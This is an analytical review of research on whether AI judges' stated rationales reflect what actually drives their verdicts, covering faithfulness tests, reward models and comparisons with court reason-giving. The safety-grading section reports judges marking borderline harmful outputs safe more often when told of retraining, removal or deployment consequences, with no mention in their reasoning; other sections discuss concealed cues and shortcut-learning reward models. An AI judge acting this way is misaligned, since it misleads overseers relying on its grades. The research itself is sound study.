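Parcalabescu and Frank object to the whole approach because they think the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the answer, but most of the tests only compare outputs with each other. A model's answer and explanation might agree because the same process produced both, or because training taught two separate processes to agree.

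To show how much the tests disagree, researchers ran eight of them on 11 models and five tasks. On one task, Llama 2 7B passed between 1 and 65 percent of the time, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much older model, almost never changed its answer, however they altered its reasoning. It therefore scored 0 percent on the tests where a faithful model should change its answer, such as the one that inserts mistakes, and 100 percent on the paraphrasing test, where a faithful model should keep its answer.

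The range for Llama 2 is less damaging than it looks because it mixes explanations written after the answer with reasoning written before it. The model also did no better than guessing on that task, so there may have been little reasoning to describe. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss because it shows that the same insensitive model can get either a perfect score or a zero.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked the tests against explanations they already knew to be faithful or unfaithful. Suppose one copy of a model believes that Rihanna is a researcher, and another believes that she is a lawyer. Both say no when asked whether she is a singer, but "because she is a researcher" is the right explanation only for the first. For that copy, a useful test should score the researcher explanation above the lawyer one. All seven tests often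 failed to beat chance, though graded scores did better than yes/no ones. In the main experiments, they supplied the false beliefs in the prompt and generated the explanations separately, so the results may not carry over to a judge's own reasons.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) says there is still no gold standard for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that newer benchmarks with known answers remain tied to particular tasks. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training models to do better on one test that alters the reasoning text didn't always improve their results on the others.

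This critique barely weakens a finding about what changes a verdict. If moving the label changes who wins, the label affects the verdict, however faithfulness is defined. The critique applies when the investigator also claims that the rationale misdescribes the judge's internal process. Often that claim isn't needed, because a developer who knows that the label changes verdicts and that the rationales never mention it already has good reason not to rely on the rationales.

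### Whether silence about a hint counts against a rationale

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale can omit a hint because it is a summary, and every summary leaves things out. Under the usual hint test, at least 80 percent of the rationales from the small models they tested counted as unfaithful. But in many settings, replacing the rationales with an ellipsis changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in some it changed up to 60 percent. So at least some of the rationales that omitted the hint affected the answer.

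They also sampled 128 rationales per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's opinion, this reached about 90 percent at *k* = 16. The obvious objection is that they were picking out lucky runs. If each rationale independently mentions the hint with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{at least one mention in } k) = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

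which is 89 percent for 16 rationales even if *p* is only 0.13. Their reply is that luck should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curves for small models stayed nearly flat when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the right option. But the formula also gives a nearly flat curve when *p* is close to zero, so the curves fit either account. The model they used to detect mentions was weak as well. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. They repeated the ellipsis test on rationales with no hint words at all and reached the same conclusion, but this check doesn't cover the sampling result.

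Their evidence that a hint can affect an answer through reasoning the model doesn't write out is stronger. But that evidence doesn't help the person whose answer lost, who receives one rationale and wouldn't find the label mentioned in it.

### Whether explanations help to predict the next verdict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's decision about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

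$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 6 of the 20 points available, or 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Some of the shortfall from 100 percent is due to the models' randomness. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6 percent, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8 percent.

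The explanations were clearly useful, but most of the gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers used an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer instead, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. Roughly nine tenths of the gain remained in the other families as well. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of self-knowledge, which is reasonable, but the effect is small.

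Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for diabetes. Comparing essays may be more like resolving moral dilemmas, since neither task has an agreed formula. The researchers note that their measure describes the average case, so it gives no assurance about any particular verdict.

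### Who decides what counts as a mention

An acknowledgement rate also depends on the method used to read the rationales. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) counted acknowledgements in three ways across 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. A keyword search found them in 74.4 percent of cases. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases that the search missed raised this to 82.6 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7 percent.

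The gap was much larger for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the search and panel together gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3 percent and Sonnet gave 53.9 percent. A typical disputed rationale mentions that a professor suggested B, then analyses the question and "also" arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the analysis as independent.

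Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems more useful for an AI judge. The models in these cases had given a different answer without the hint, so a claim that they reached the hinted answer independently is probably false. Counting that claim as disclosure would reward the judge for a misleading account.

The choice can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the search and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), describes the relative rankings as stable. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but its confidence interval, from 0.16 to 0.90, is too wide to support that description. Young recommends reporting a range, here 70 to 83 percent, and publishing the exact instructions given to the reading model.

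An investigator should also state whether the reader saw the model's reasoning text or only its final answer. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Someone contesting a grade will often see only the final answer.

### How often a flagged verdict is a true case

Suppose 5 percent of a judge's verdicts are conclusion-first. A test catches 80 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 percent of the others (its specificity). Out of 1,000 verdicts, it flags 40 of the 50 true cases and 95 of the 950 others. The chance that a flagged verdict is a true case is then

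$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{40}{135} \approx 30\%.$$

A specificity of 90 percent isn't especially low. The best of Mittal and Arike's three reading models reached only about 60 percent on whole solutions.

A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 32 of the 40 true cases again and about 10 of the 95 false alarms, so 77 percent of the verdicts flagged twice would be true cases. But if 60 of the false alarms were easy pairs, where the verdict looks settled early and also stays the same when the reasoning is edited, the second test would flag all 60 again, along with three or four of the other 35. Only about 34 percent of the verdicts flagged twice would then be true cases.

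Nobody knows the real base rate for AI judges, but the results give an estimate of it. If the test flags a share *f* of all verdicts, the share of true cases is about

$$\pi = \frac{f - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10}.$$

If 13.5 percent of verdicts are flagged, π is 5 percent, and if 31 percent are flagged, π is 30 percent. About 77 percent of the second judge's flagged verdicts would be true cases. These estimates are only as good as the assumed sensitivity and specificity, which have to come from cases where the investigator already knows the truth.

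### One judge, four results

Take again the judge that decided 200 pairs under both labellings. Its verdict followed the label in 44 pairs, went against it in 12, and stayed the same in 144, a net shift of 16 points. Suppose this time that none of the 44 rationales mentions the label. When the judge is forced to give a verdict before it writes its first word, that verdict matches the final one 82 percent of the time. A probe at the same point predicts the verdict with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a classifier that sees only the prompt's text.

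Two conclusions about the judge as a whole are safe. A split of 44 to 12 is very unlikely to be chance, so the label changes some of the judge's verdicts. The judge's rationales also rarely disclose this effect. None of the 44 mentioned it, so the true rate of disclosure is probably below 7 percent.

The early forced verdicts show that the judge can usually reach its verdict without writing anything, but not that the label determined that verdict. Most of the early agreement may come from the 144 pairs where the label made no visible difference, while the pairs it did affect may have been undecided until late in the reasoning. The investigator can test this by forcing verdicts before the first word under both labellings. If the net shift is already 16 points, the label affects the verdicts before the judge writes anything. If the shift is close to zero at the start and 16 points at the end,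 the label affects the verdicts through the reasoning, which would be motivated reasoning but not conclusion-first. Even a 16-point shift at the start wouldn't show whether different reasons could have changed the verdicts, because nobody has altered the reasons yet.

The probe adds very little evidence that the judge had already decided. Its lead over the text classifier is small, and Han and colleagues showed that a probe can pick up the next name a model is about to write. The result isn't evidence that the judge was undecided either, since a different probe might have found more.

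The evidence about a single verdict is weaker. Suppose an answer lost to one with the expert label, and nobody has swapped the labels on that pair. If the investigator assigned the label at random in each pair, the labelled answer would win about 116 of the 200, made up of the 44 pairs that follow the label and half of the 144 stable ones. After allowing for 12 chance disagreements, the label decided about 32 of those wins, so the chance that it decided this one is about 28 percent. If the investigator swaps the labels and the winner changes, the chance rises to about 73 percent, as before.

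The fact that this rationale omits the label doesn't raise either figure, because this judge's rationales omit it whether or not it affected the verdict. The 82 percent figure also doesn't show that this verdict was conclusion-first. Showing that would require testing this pair with forced verdicts and altered reasons.

### Matching patterns to conclusions

Each row below assumes that the investigator has repeated identical prompts to measure noise.

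| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts follow the label, forced verdicts already do so at the start, and altering the reasons changes little | The label often settles the verdict early, and the reasoning is conclusion-first | Put a factual error in the labelled answer to see whether the merits can still overturn the verdict |
| Verdicts follow the label at the end but not at the start, and exchanging the rationales moves the verdicts | The label works through the reasoning | Resample from the sentences that describe the labelled answer |
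| Verdicts ignore the label, are settled early, and change when the favoured answer gets a factual error | The judge decides early on the merits, at least for this cue | Repeat on closely matched pairs |
| The verdict survives every edit to the reasoning | The judge may know the answer, repair the edits or ignore its reasons | Edit the answers to match, and use the judge's own resampled sentences |
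| Many verdicts change when the label moves, but about equally in both directions | Noise, or biases that cancel out | Compare with the noise rate, then split the pairs by topic |
| Verdicts follow the label and rationales mention it | The judge is influenced; disclosure depends on what the mentions say | Have two readers sort the mentions into those that rely on the label, reject it or only repeat it |
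| No tested cue moves the verdicts, but the judge's standards change with the winner | An untested cue, answer order or chance may be deciding close pairs | Swap the order of the answers, then search automatically for new cues |
| A probe predicts verdicts before the reasoning, but other tests find no early commitment | The activations contain information related to the verdict, which may not be settled | Compare with probes for the next name and with a text-only classifier, then steer |

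## What hidden reasons do to grading, training and appeals

When a rationale hides the cause of a verdict, the consequences depend on how people use it. In safety grading, they may release a model because of the verdict.

### Safety grades and what they are for

Before releasing a model, developers often collect its responses to risky requests and have an AI judge mark each one safe or unsafe. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the marks change when the judge is told what they will be used for. The researchers assembled 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and one benchmark of general quality, MT-Bench. Some were plainly safe, some were refusals and some were overtly harmful. The rest were borderline or flawed, such as an answer that correctly explains which household chemicals react to form toxic vapour but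 leaves out the warnings.

Three judges graded each of 1,520 responses under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline instructions said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. Each of the other three added a short notice that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The responses were the same under all four sets, so the notice was the only deliberate difference.

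The effect was clearest on HarmBench's 150 borderline responses. The table gives the percentage that each judge marked unsafe.

| Judge | No notice | Low scores: retraining | Low scores: removal | High scores: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

The largest drop, from 33.1 to 23.3 percent (30 percent in relative terms), came from the promise of deployment, although the paper's discussion attributes it to the threat of removal. The researchers had expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, and they call the result a paradox. The result is less puzzling if the judges tend to favour the model they are grading, because leniency helps that model under all three notices.

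The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two safety benchmarks, but their full results show average drops of only 0.3 to 2.7 points when every benchmark and type of response counts equally. Of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 didn't move. The three notices share one baseline run, though, so an unusually strict baseline would make the judgments under all three look lenient. On WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter on all four types of response when the notice promised deployment.

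The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought in 4,560 judgments for signs that it had taken the notice into account, and found none. They didn't check the other two judges, which gave a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. A rate near zero would fit the results for author and date labels. But the search terms included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by chance somewhere in thousands of texts about harmful requests. An exact zero may therefore mean that the search didn't work, and somebody should read a sample of the chains of thought.

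Suppose the result holds, and a developer releases a model only if the judge marks fewer than 25 percent of its borderline responses unsafe. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the model fails without the notice and passes with it. An auditor who reads all 150 rationales would probably notice nothing, because about 15 verdicts have changed and borderline responses are designed so that there is a decent argument for calling them "safe". The auditor would do better to ask for the judge's full instructions, remove anything about consequences, and run the 150 responses again.

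Under each notice, Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged 7.3 percent of HarmBench's safe responses instead of 10 percent, but it also caught fewer of the overtly harmful ones. The notice seems to make the judge less willing to call a response unsafe, rather than simply worse at judging. A developer could detect this shift by mixing in responses whose correct labels are known and grading them under exactly the same instructions.

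### How training spreads a shortcut

When the AI judge is a reward model, another model learns its shortcuts in training. Suppose 80 percent of good answers contain a bulleted list but only 20 percent of poor ones do, and a reward model scores answers only by whether they have one. Given a good answer and a poor one, it picks the good one when only that one has a list (0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent of pairs) and the poor one when only that one has a list (0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent). In the remaining 32 percent it picks at random and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 64 + 16 = 80 percent, which would look respectable on a benchmark.

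A developer then trains another model on the reward model's grades. That model learns to put a list in every answer because lists keep raising its grades, though they may not improve the answers. Once every answer has a list, every comparison is a tie, and the reward model's accuracy on the new answers is 50 percent.

In this kind of training, the trained model learns from the grade and not from the rationale, so a bad rationale does no harm by itself. If a reward model scored the better answer higher on its merits but gave an irrelevant rationale about formatting, training would still reward the merits. The rationale is useful as evidence of what drove the grade, but only if it is faithful.

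### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well AI judges' reasons match those of human experts. They split the experts' comments on each pair of answers into three to seven separate points, then asked each judge for a fixed number of reasons, such as its top five. A language model scored how well each reason matched each human point, from 0 to 1. A reason could count towards only one point, so a single sweeping remark couldn't earn credit for several. If *S* is the best total score that such a matching can reach on an example and *H* is the number of human points, then over *N* examples

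$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}.$$

In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert made four points: answer A never names the game, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, while answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose B. o3 found three of the four points, including the broken limit, and scored 75 percent. o3-mini found none of the four and scored zero. It praised B's emojis and its heading, which read "Under 100 Characters".

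Over the whole benchmark, the two models picked the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The reasons o3-mini gave suggest that a false heading might have misled it, but confirming this would require editing the adverts.

The best of the 19 models tested scored about 0.4. That score is low partly because five reasons can't match seven points, and two experts wouldn't list exactly the same points either. The differences between models are more informative than their distance from 1.

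Wang and colleagues then trained reward models in two ways. One version received a reward whenever its verdict was right. The other's reward was its verdict score multiplied by its score for matching the human reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reasons received nothing.

| Training | Rationale consistency, general benchmark (%) | Rationale consistency, creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
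| Before this training | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The researchers think this model often chose the winner first and then praised it. Another possible explanation is that the model dropped its comparisons because they earned no reward, regardless of when it reached its verdict. Rewarding the reasons improved results by 12 points on the general benchmark, but by only 1.4 on creative writing, which had different annotators. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to the kind of comments in the training data.

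The choice of reward model also affected the models trained on its grades. On Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model trained with the second reward model scored 69 percent on creative writing, and the model trained with the first scored 62 percent. On the remaining hard prompts, they scored 21 and 19 percent respectively, with overlapping margins of error.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

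In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They used each one to train a copy of the same small model, and the grades rose steadily in both cases. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on outside tests, but the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

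The researchers used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the two reward models' rationales with reference rationales. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the main point, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. The researchers call a correct verdict with such reasons "spurious correctness". In their example, someone says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason.

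RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't show that bad reasons caused the collapse. The researchers also looked at how well two benchmark scores predicted the quality of the trained models. On HelpSteer3, the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with that quality, compared with 0.37 for plain accuracy. But this contrast seems to depend on RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models with every score listed, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81, and six cases are too few to tell those apart.

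The R-Align training method gives a reward model a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and a second model confirms that its rationale captures the reference's main reasons, and 0 otherwise. The reward model is then used to train another model, which started with an average score of 53.9 on eight tests. Its average rose to 61.7 with a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained using R-Align, and to 59.4 with one of the same size trained on verdicts alone.

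However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference rationales after seeing which answer was supposed to win, so those rationales are conclusion-first. They may still name the right considerations, but a reward model trained to match them learns to write the defence a capable model would produce for a known verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on the benchmark, at 1.6 to 5.6 percent, but that rate partly measures how closely its reasoning matches rationales it wrote itself.

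### Scoring reasons without a reference

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DECERT, a method for scoring a judge's rationale without a reference rationale. Other models break the judge's rationale into separate claims and score it on three things. Soundness means the two answers support the claims and the claims follow from each other. Coverage means the rationale deals with the important differences between the answers, as listed by a model that hasn't seen the rationale. Decision support means the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

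The last score assumes the worst about anything the rationale leaves out. For programming questions, DECERT gives correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a judge picks B and establishes only that B is clearer. In the worst case A is better on everything else, so the support for B is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

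$$\frac{1 + (-0.70)}{2} = 0.15.$$

If the judge had instead shown that B is more correct and follows the instructions better, the support would be 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score 0.65. So a judge gets little credit for calling the winner "clearer".

The overall quality of a rationale is the geometric mean of the three scores, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third. A right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. When all the sampled judgments on a pair are right, DECERT trains the judge to prefer the one with the best rationale over the one with the worst, whereas training on verdicts alone would get no signal from that pair.

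### Better reasons or better-looking reasons

All three methods reward a judge for giving a right verdict with a good rationale, whether or not the rationale determined the verdict. A judge could pick the winner from a cue and then list the faults that experts usually mention. DECERT comes closest to testing whether the two are connected, but it requires only that the reasons be good enough to support the verdict, not that they produced it.

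When Wang and colleagues trained a model by rewarding only its reasons, the reasons improved, but the model's verdicts began to contradict them.

Their reward may even discourage a judge from admitting to a cue. It gives more credit when the matching reasons come early in the list. At each position that holds a matching reason, it takes the share of reasons so far that match, adds these shares up and divides by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the judge's first two reasons match two of them. If it first adds an honest statement that the expert label influenced it, the matches move to second and third place:

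$$\frac{1/1 + 2/2}{4} = 0.50, \qquad \frac{1/2 + 2/3}{4} \approx 0.29.$$

The judge gets about 40 percent less reward when its answers are candid. If the label is affecting its verdicts, this training would teach it not to disclose that.

Human reasons are an imperfect standard. People can write fluent reasons for an answer they rejected, as Wu's annotators did, so the experts may have thought of some of their reasons after choosing. An AI judge could also faithfully report a consideration that no human mentioned, which would count against it under this standard.

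Some evidence suggests that written reasons do influence verdicts. With the same training examples, rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised the accuracy of the larger of Wang's two reward models from 75.7 to 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons. But learning to name specific errors might improve how a model reads the answers, which could make its verdicts more accurate even if the written text still had no influence on them.

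Sun and colleagues also found that adding the pairs that differ only in their rationales raised the share of cases a judge got right in both answer orders, by 6.2 points on one benchmark and 3.5 on another. Answer order is a cue, so the training may have reduced its influence as well as improved the prose. However, this share also rises when a judge simply becomes more accurate.

They also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact. The rationale reflected the change 89 percent of the time for their trained Llama model, up from 65 percent for the original. This shows that the rationale depends on the answers, but not that the verdict depends on the rationale, and the researchers write that their results do not establish faithfulness.

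A direct test would compare a reward model trained on verdicts alone with one trained on verdicts and reasons. It would move the expert label in the inputs to both models, then swap their rationales before they give a verdict. If the second model's verdicts shift less when the label moves and follow the swapped rationales more closely, training has made its reasons affect its verdicts. If only its acknowledgement rate and style have changed, training has improved only how the reasons look.

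Errors in the preferences matter more in training than in grading, because they can do a lot of damage before the usual accuracy check reveals them. Wu found this by reversing labels.

### When the grader can read the reasoning

A developer can show the AI judge a model's chain of thought along with its answer. This could help the judge find mistakes or persuade it to accept them. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten judges with and without the chain of thought. On 500 factual questions, the answering model, Qwen3-8B, got only 23.2 percent right.

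The researchers report errors as shares of all answers. The table converts their figures into shares of the wrong and right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only (%) | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning shown (%) | Right answers rejected, answer only (%) | Right answers rejected, reasoning shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 19 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
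| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. In one example, the question was who the girl in a Green Day video was. The answer was wrong, but the reasoning told a coherent story about a fan who had taken part in the shoot. The two strongest judges instead caught more errors when they saw the reasoning, but they also rejected more correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected almost half of the correct answers, yet its overall accuracy rose from 76 to 84 percent because most of the answers it judged were wrong.

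An easier set of questions would have hidden the problem. On school mathematics, where 94 percent of the answers were right, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its accuracy as a judge from 75 to 95 percent. With the reasoning, it accepted 99 percent of the answers, and accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 94 percent.

Every judge, including the strong ones, was more likely to accept wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 rather than Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model. Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning to find out what affected the judgments. Inserting true but irrelevant facts, which makes the text less fluent, made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer. Inserting false facts had a larger effect. The judgments therefore depended on both the content of the reasoning and its fluency.

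Conclusion-first reasoning is more dangerous when a weak judge's verdicts are used for training. If a model settles on a wrong answer and then writes a fluent defence of it, a weak judge that reads the defence will often accept the answer. The resulting reward trains the model both to repeat the mistake and to keep defending it.

### What an appeal can correct

An appeal mostly addresses the judge's stated reasons. The losing side points to a rule that the judge misread or a fact that the judge overlooked, and a higher court corrects it. This changes the outcome only if the mistaken reason influenced the original decision. In the war crimes experiment, an appeal court could have corrected every sentence that the federal judges wrote about precedent without removing the influence of the defendant's characteristics. If it had sent a case back, the same judge could have reached the same result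 with better reasons.

Legal duties to give reasons generally rest on the assumption that the stated reasons are the real ones. Article 31 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations text on which many countries base their arbitration statutes, requires an award to "state the reasons upon which it is based" unless the parties agree otherwise. Rule 52 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge who tries a case without a jury to state findings of fact and conclusions of law. Neither provision includes a way to check that the stated reasons led to the decision.

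Courts occasionally check whether an official's stated reason is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court reviewed a decision to add a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary of Commerce said the data would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, and that his department had later sought out the request that supplied this reason. The Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back. It accepted that officials may start with a preferred policy and have further reasons they don't state, but it objected that this stated reason didn't match the evidence of how the decision was made.

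That evidence came from emails and memos, which losing parties rarely get to see. AI can make the gap harder to spot because it makes good reasons easy to produce. When a model drafts the reasoning after the judge has decided, as in the Shenzhen court, an appeal court may find little wrong with the argument, whatever led to the decision.

In the largest experiment so far, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant with only general training, and the third received no assistant. The judges used it mainly for legal research and help with writing. When a district had a typical share of its judges in the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell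 slightly, and the quality of written opinions rose slightly.

Mehmood and colleagues treat the appeal rate as a sign that quality didn't suffer. It may be, but people decide whether to appeal partly by reading the opinion. If the assistant helps judges write more convincing reasons, losing parties will find less to attack even when the decisions are no better. To assess the decisions separately from the written reasons, other judges could decide a sample of the same cases from the files, without seeing the opinions.

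Some courts have started to limit the use of AI. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September 2026 restricting judges' use of generative AI, on the ground that judging must remain a fundamentally human responsibility. In June, India's Supreme Court moved towards formal rules with draft regulations, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, which contrasts them with other judiciaries' scattered guidance.

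Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The article also raises the question of how to detect such reliance when there are no obvious signs such as invented citations. Experts interviewed for Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) link AI to a rise in challenges to awards.

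These limits concern who does the reasoning, so a human judge can comply with them fully and still write reasons for a verdict fixed from the start. Someone contesting an AI judge's verdict has one advantage because a reviewer can rerun the same case with a detail changed. In the 200-pair example, swapping the labels on the disputed pair was far more informative than reading the rationale. An appeal procedure that lets people challenge only the written reasons would leave them without the most useful evidence.

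## Judging procedures that make reasons count

A developer who finds that labels change an AI judge's verdicts can change the judging procedure instead of retraining the judge. Training on rationales may only make the rationales look better. The procedure can hide the cue, ask for reasons before the verdict, score fixed criteria separately, finalize the evidence before scoring it, or require reasons for both sides. Courts have long asked for reasons before the verdict. Lawyers expect a judge who has to write reasons to notice when an opinion "won't write", meaning that the intended ruling can't be justified on paper.

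### Making court judges write first

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this expectation on serving Chinese judges. In the main case, two men rob a woman in her car and flee on an accomplice's motorcycle. She chases them and hits the motorcycle, and one of them dies. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter. Some also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day. The bribery was to be tried separately and had no bearing on self-defence.

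Some judges decided at once, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding. An early version of the experiment, with 145 judges from Zhejiang province, produced these average sentences:

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned (years) | Bribe not mentioned (years) | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
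| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing first reduced the bribe's effect on judges, but with only about 25 judges in each group, the reduction was significant only at the 10 percent level, so the true reduction could be close to zero. The published article reports that judges who wrote first were significantly less affected by the bribe.

The same judges sentenced a worker who had stolen from his colleagues. Some read that he had a recent conviction for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. That information added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures. This is a good sign, because a useful remedy should reduce the effect of the cue but not the effect of the merits.

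The one-minute wait makes Liu's result hard to apply to AI. Waiting worked about as well as writing, so the judges may have benefited from thinking again, regardless of what they wrote. A language model computes only while it reads or produces text, so a pause gives it no time to think, and rows of dots didn't improve the accuracy of the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. An AI judge would therefore have to benefit from the content of its reasons, an effect that Liu's experiment doesn't isolate.

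Liu also found that delegating the writing, as judges do when law clerks draft their opinions, reinforced the judges' biases. The Shenzhen court divides the work similarly, with a language model writing the reasoning after the judge's initial decision.

### Reasons for and against

Judges who write only the reasons for their first impression may become more attached to it. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, therefore asked Swedish judges for reasons on both sides. The judges read about an assault trial in which a witness, Tony T, had recently served two years for weapons offences. One group listed reasons why his conviction would and would not affect his credibility before answering a question about it. The other group answered the question without listing reasons first.

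| Group | Judges | Conviction not relevant (%) | Somewhat relevant (%) | Clearly or strongly relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, no reasons | 143 | 76 | 20 | 5 |
| Professional, reasons on both sides | 96 | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Lay, no reasons | 201 | 63 | 30 | 7 |
| Lay, reasons on both sides | 171 | 61 | 30 | 8 |

The researchers estimated an 87 percent probability that the exercise made professional judges give the conviction less weight, and a 38 percent probability for lay judges. They describe the first figure as weak evidence. It depends heavily on the seven professionals who called the conviction clearly or strongly relevant, all of whom were in the group that gave no reasons. If those seven had been spread at random among the 239 professionals, the chance of all of them being in that group would have been about 3 percent. However, we chose this comparison after seeing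 the results.

The judges who remained in the reasons group may also have been more careful to begin with, because fewer professionals returned the longer questionnaire and Zenker and colleagues excluded anyone in that group who hadn't written reasons. Most participants also dismissed the conviction without help, which left little bias to remove.

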